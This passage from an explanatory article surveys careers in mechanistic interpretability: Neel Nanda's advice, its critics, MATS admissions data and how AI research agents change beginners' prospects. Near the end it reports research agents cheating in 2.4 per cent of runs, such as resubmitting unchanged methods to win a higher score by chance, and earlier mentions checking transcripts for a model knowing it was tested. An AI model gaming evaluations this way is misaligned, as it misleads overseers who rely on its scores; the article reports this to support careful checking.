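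Projects can still start from curiosity, but the team aims to know within about two weeks whether one is promising. At the end, the researcher should be able to predict how some intervention will change what the model does. The team often suggests that early-career researchers choose a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days and then reconsider. It did something similar with transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training, first looking for any strange behaviour and for signs that the model knew it was being tested. The team found its work much less productive before it had a goal in mind.

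### The dispute over direction

Critics had doubted interpretability's value for safety well before Nanda changed course. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejected most of the 20 ways Nanda had suggested interpretability might help. He argued that detecting deception from a model's internals was out of reach, and that researchers had better options, such as designing systems that reason in plain English. He pointed to a study of a two-layer model in which researchers revised their explanation of a simple behaviour four times, and it still recovered only 86 per cent of the model's performance. He also worried that successful interpretability could help make AI more powerful.

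He thought too many junior safety researchers were choosing the field. A commenter who strongly disagreed with his main argument conceded that this was probably true, given his figures. Another suggested that juniors could do productive work on almost nothing except interpretability, and that its endless puzzles taught useful technical skills anyway. If so, the field is crowded partly because it is easy to enter, which Nanda promotes as an advantage.

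Segerie later became more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and related techniques, while Nanda was losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. They partly agree on careers, though. In his guide, Nanda advises people who care mainly about safety to consider more neglected fields, particularly AI control (finding ways to use AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm) and scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise AI whose work humans struggle to check).

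Others think Nanda gave up on the ambitious aim too soon. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that a safety method nobody understands may fail without warning when AI changes. As evidence of progress, Gao cites recent circuits of about six channels and neurons that explain behaviour about as complex as the IOI circuit does. The IOI circuit has more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gao's team trained new models specifically to have simple circuits. Gao acknowledges this, and also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. One commenter replied that nobody could hold all the detail of a model in their head, and that nobody can be sure of any single answer without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model.

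Nanda and his colleagues want ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, and say they would welcome a complicated method that performed well on a real task. They think an additional researcher will probably achieve more with the pragmatic approach. One critic objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work was for. The team accepts that undirected curiosity may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, but replies that the hard part is knowing which ideas deserve years of persistence.

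Nanda's team also describes an exception to the two-week limit. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has often done well by following its curiosity, and on one project it spent a month or two without a clear goal. Nanda's team attributes this success to excellent research taste and early access to new models that nobody has studied. A newcomer has neither, so the limit suits beginners better than it suits some experts.

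*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, objects that scores will displace understanding, because researchers will keep the methods that beat simpler alternatives, whether or not those methods explain anything. Sparse autoencoders partly support this objection, since they lost several such comparisons and still revealed things nobody had thought to look for. But the team also accepts a correct prediction about the model's behaviour as validation, and a good explanation should be able to provide one.

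The newest challenge is to one of Nanda's reasons for giving up on plain circuit-finding, that the components lacked clear meanings. Cammarata argues that an early image model looked tangled because of ordinary design flaws, not because of a tendency to pack unrelated concepts together. With a better design but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports that neurons in language models are also predictable and can be described concisely. If this holds up, Nanda's reason no longer applies, but researchers would still need to work out what to do with a circuit once they had found it.

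### Following an old guide

A newcomer who follows Nanda's 2022 steps will still learn useful things. Taking apart a modular-addition model involves the same coding, patching and skepticism as newer work, and mini-projects don't have to be original. This is why Nanda put his warning about fads after the second stage.

The exercise becomes a problem if the newcomer spends months turning it into a paper. Many researchers have already done similar work, and Nanda's team holds projects on toy models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard because those models' quirks may not appear in modern ones. Before the first sprint, the newcomer should look for recent work on the problem and be able to explain what people could learn about a current model from a result.

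Even the December 2025 advice is becoming dated. It recommends reading a model's written reasoning as one of the first things to try, but, as Lindsey points out, newer models can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can carry out about seven successive steps of arithmetic this way, compared with about four for the next best model in the same test. A newcomer can still begin with the written reasoning, but has more reason to investigate further than Nanda's team had with Gemini.

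## Finding a mentor and a job, and the odds

Newcomers working alone have to judge when a project is failing, which is one of the slowest skills to learn. An experienced mentor can often tell in a few minutes. Nanda says that when he began supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made. He considers pressing his MATS scholars to drop failing projects one of the most valuable things he does for them.

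### Applying to Nanda's stream

Nanda asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They send him a write-up and a short summary, and can spend up to two extra hours on the summary. Study beforehand doesn't count towards the limit, so someone without an ML background can prepare for months and still apply on the same terms as everyone else.

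Nanda most wants to learn something new from an application. He looks for a hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both. He also rewards a good choice of problem, technical skill and skepticism. By those standards, an applicant who finds that a promising refusal direction only tracks alarming words should do better than one who reports a dramatic effect without checking it. He strongly recommends using AI because he wants to see how people work with the tools they would actually use. But he holds applicants responsible for their code and writing, and rejects anything that reads like "LLM slop".

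A twelve-hour work sample is a lot to ask, but Nanda wants the best researchers rather than the people who look best on paper. He admits that his judgements are still very noisy. The work sample helps outsiders because a physicist and a doctoral student in machine learning face the same task, though the doctoral student may have the advantage of years of practice on similar tasks.

About 32 applicants get into the exploration phase, which is paid and online. They spend three weeks part-time on study and mini-projects, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda picks about eight of them, largely based on the sprint, for twelve weeks in person, so about one in four get through. His announcement doesn't give the number of applicants, so the odds of getting into the exploration phase can't be calculated from it.

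Applications for Nanda's last two rounds of 2025 closed on 29 August and 23 December. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists the same group sizes for the second round, with the exploration phase in February and the research phase from June to August 2026. Applications for that round opened about a month before those for other streams, so anyone waiting for the general MATS announcement could have missed it.

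Most people in the exploration phase don't continue with Nanda, but some still get a lot out of it. In MATS 8.0, the summer 2025 cohort, five of them found other mentors in the programme, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now mentors for MATS, says on his MATS page that he will interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take. Nanda warns that some participants find the competition very stressful, and that people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time.

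### Other ways to find a mentor

Nanda answers every email asking for mentorship by suggesting that the sender apply to his stream. He advises newcomers to write to less prominent people, such as the first author of a paper or somebody who joined a research team in the last six months, because they get fewer emails and have more time. Plenty of people also seem willing to supervise. MATS accepted only 27 per cent of would-be mentors for its winter 2026 programme, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

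A good email is short and opens with the most impressive thing about the sender, which can be a project instead of a degree. The request is small, such as a chat about the recipient's paper, and the email links to work that builds on that paper. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that there is a decent chance he will reply if it takes him no more than a minute.

Nanda is lukewarm about PhDs, and admits he is biased because he doesn't have one. A PhD gives people unusual freedom to go deep on a topic and practise setting their own research agenda. But it can take four to six years, usually pays badly, and depends heavily on the supervisor. He recommends speaking privately to a supervisor's current students and choosing someone with time over someone famous. He also advises students to reconsider at least every six months whether they have a better option.

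### Who gets in, and what happens to them

Nanda points out that five of his eight scholars in MATS 8.0 had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. This is decent evidence that capable people can learn the field quickly, but those five scholars may have known plenty of machine learning.

He also lists the backgrounds of 33 scholars from his four most recent cohorts as of August 2025. Thirteen were doctoral students, recent PhD graduates, master's students or postdocs in machine learning. Ten came from other fields: five former software engineers, two quantitative traders, a physicist, a neuroscientist and an entrepreneur. The other ten were undergraduates and independent researchers, who could have studied any subject. People without a machine-learning degree do get in, but the list doesn't show how many had never trained a model before they started preparing. A trader or neuroscientist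 may well have done so at work.

Of the roughly 50 people Nanda had mentored by mid-2025, seven (14 per cent) were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two alumni led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. The 14 per cent probably understates how well his scholars do, since some had only just finished and others may not have wanted a company job. Somebody who has just opened his guide has a much lower chance of getting such a job, because Nanda chose the people he mentored.

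Nanda says almost all his recent scholars have published at a major conference as joint first authors, but this record doesn't show how much is due to his teaching and how much to his choice of people. Suppose 1,000 people work through the guide and Nanda takes the eight applicants who are already best at research. If all eight publish a paper, his scholars have a success rate of 100 per cent, but only 0.8 per cent of the guide's readers have published with him. Some of the eight might have published without his help.

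Survivorship bias adds to the problem, because people who give up rarely write about it. In *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, MATS describes a survey of 123 alumni who chose to respond. Most worked at AI safety organisations, and respondents credited MATS more with giving them connections and a stronger CV than with teaching them skills directly. MATS warns that the survey overrepresents successful alumni.

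Joseph Bloom is one of the better-documented career-changers. He studied computational biology and statistics, joined Nanda's stream in MATS 5.0, and now heads the model transparency team at the AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. He also maintained TransformerLens for a time and wrote SAE Lens, a software package for sparse autoencoders, so employers could look at his public work. He is an imperfect example of someone starting without a machine-learning background, because statistics covers much of the same mathematics.

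Unsuccessful applicants appear mostly in statistics. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. As a group, they did better than first-timers, mainly because they passed the early stages more often. They may have improved, or people who came close the first time may have been more likely to try again. MATS can't tell which, because its form asked only whether they had applied before.

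### What MATS learned about its own admissions

Getting into MATS has become much harder. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that the acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. An analysis by MATS (2026), dated 10 May, compares the summer 2026 cohort with earlier ones. It names no author, but it draws on internal admissions records and uses "we" for MATS, and a mention of "project memory" suggests that an AI agent did some of the work.

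The analysis includes MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which gives these figures for all streams:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The empirical track, which includes interpretability, made offers to 107 of its 1,683 applicants, or about one in 16. Most of the others were rejected at the second stage, where AI models graded each application. Research skills counted for 50 per cent of the score, technical skills for 35 and soft skills for 15. Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical score, or 17.5 per cent of the total. Software engineering made up another 10.5 per cent of the total and mathematics 7.

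Career-changers could also lose points because MATS multiplied the research mark by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to their chosen streams, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. For example, a research mark of 80 out of 100 would add 40 points to a physicist's total if the research was directly relevant, but only 24 if it was distant. That 16-point loss is almost as much as a perfect mark in machine-learning engineering would add. A few solid interpretability projects could therefore help the physicist more than another engineering course, as long as the graders count them as relevant experience.

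Nanda selects his scholars separately, so these odds don't apply to his selection process. But 23 of his trainees also appeared in the general process, and MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that only nine of them passed the second stage. Streams still ranked eight of the 14 who failed it (57 per cent), compared with 19 per cent of everyone who reached the final stage in the empirical track.

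The sample is tiny, and Nanda himself may have ranked some of the eight, so the results are weak evidence that he sees talent the score misses. The 14 had an average score of 2.12, compared with 1.78 for other rejected applicants and 2.46 for those who reached the final stage. MATS concludes that the 14 were clearly below its bar, though it adds that the score isn't meant to capture what Nanda looks for.

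MATS also looked at CodeSignal, a commercial programming test it had used in earlier rounds. Across three cohorts, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a 70 to 78 per cent chance of having outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found almost no relationship between admitted applicants' scores and their mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Programming skill could still matter for research. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, so most of the weak programmers had already been rejected, and the remaining differences may have been too small to affect the ratings.

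Other information from the applications didn't do much to predict mentors' ratings either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that all the features tested together explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. Each calculation used fewer than 70 people, and models fitted to so few people usually predict less accurately for new ones. MATS calls fine distinctions among its strongest candidates "largely guesswork". A rejection is therefore weak evidence that somebody can't do research, and it makes sense to apply to several programmes and try again. Publication record was the most consistent predictor, which supports Nanda's advice to finish projects and put them online.

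### What employers want

Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers. This is compatible with the CodeSignal result, because fellowship projects usually involve a few people writing new code to answer one question, rather than working in a company's huge shared codebase. Nanda has little advice on learning to work in a huge codebase, beyond practising in bigger ones and programming alongside someone more experienced.

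Software engineers moving into the field already have a skill that Nanda's curriculum doesn't teach. Physicists and mathematicians may find the research more familiar but struggle with the job. MATS's data suggest that interpretability mentors care more about mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors care more about software engineering. Software engineers who can't find a place in interpretability might therefore have better luck in control or oversight.

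The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors thought 77 per cent of the 56 scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 41 per cent could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab. These figures are opinions, not outcomes, and the scholars had already got through selection and training.

Nanda describes hiring as a bet made with little information. Employers look for evidence that is hard to fake, and he thinks completed research is the best kind. They also trust references from people they know. This helps explain why MATS alumni value the connections so highly, and puts people who have always worked alone at a disadvantage that even good work may not fully remove.

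### What AI leaves for beginners to do

Nanda gave most of this advice in 2025, before AI agents could do as much research as they can now. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks, in small models. The agents proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again.

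For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

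Agents also did well against human experts who could learn from their results as they went. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 experts the same eight machine-learning problems and had them design one experiment after another, while a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed on average less than half the computing time to match the best expert on each problem, and it cost about a thirtieth as much. Both studies used problems with quick, automatic scores. Nanda tells beginners to start with skills that also give fast feedback, so agents are already strong at a lot of what a newcomer learns first.

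Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Most models scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, since the best model reached 69 per cent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

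The gap offers beginners limited reassurance, because the 77 per cent comes from experienced researchers and nobody has shown that a newcomer would beat the models. Each model was scored on only 92 pairs, so its score could be off by about ten points. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* argued that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. The tests need to be built carefully because agents sometimes cheat. The team found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, including attempts to get a higher score by chance by resubmitting an unchanged method. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to look for cheating, but still checked by hand every case it flagged. Newcomers can learn this kind of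 checking, and Nanda's exercises, such as listing the ways a result could be false, are good practice for it.

Beginners who can only run standard experiments will find it harder to be useful to a mentor who has AI agents. Nanda already partly accounts for this in his application by letting people use AI and judging what they produce with it. As agents improve, he will learn less about applicants from a competent set of experiments, and probably more from their choice of problem and the doubts they raise about their own results.
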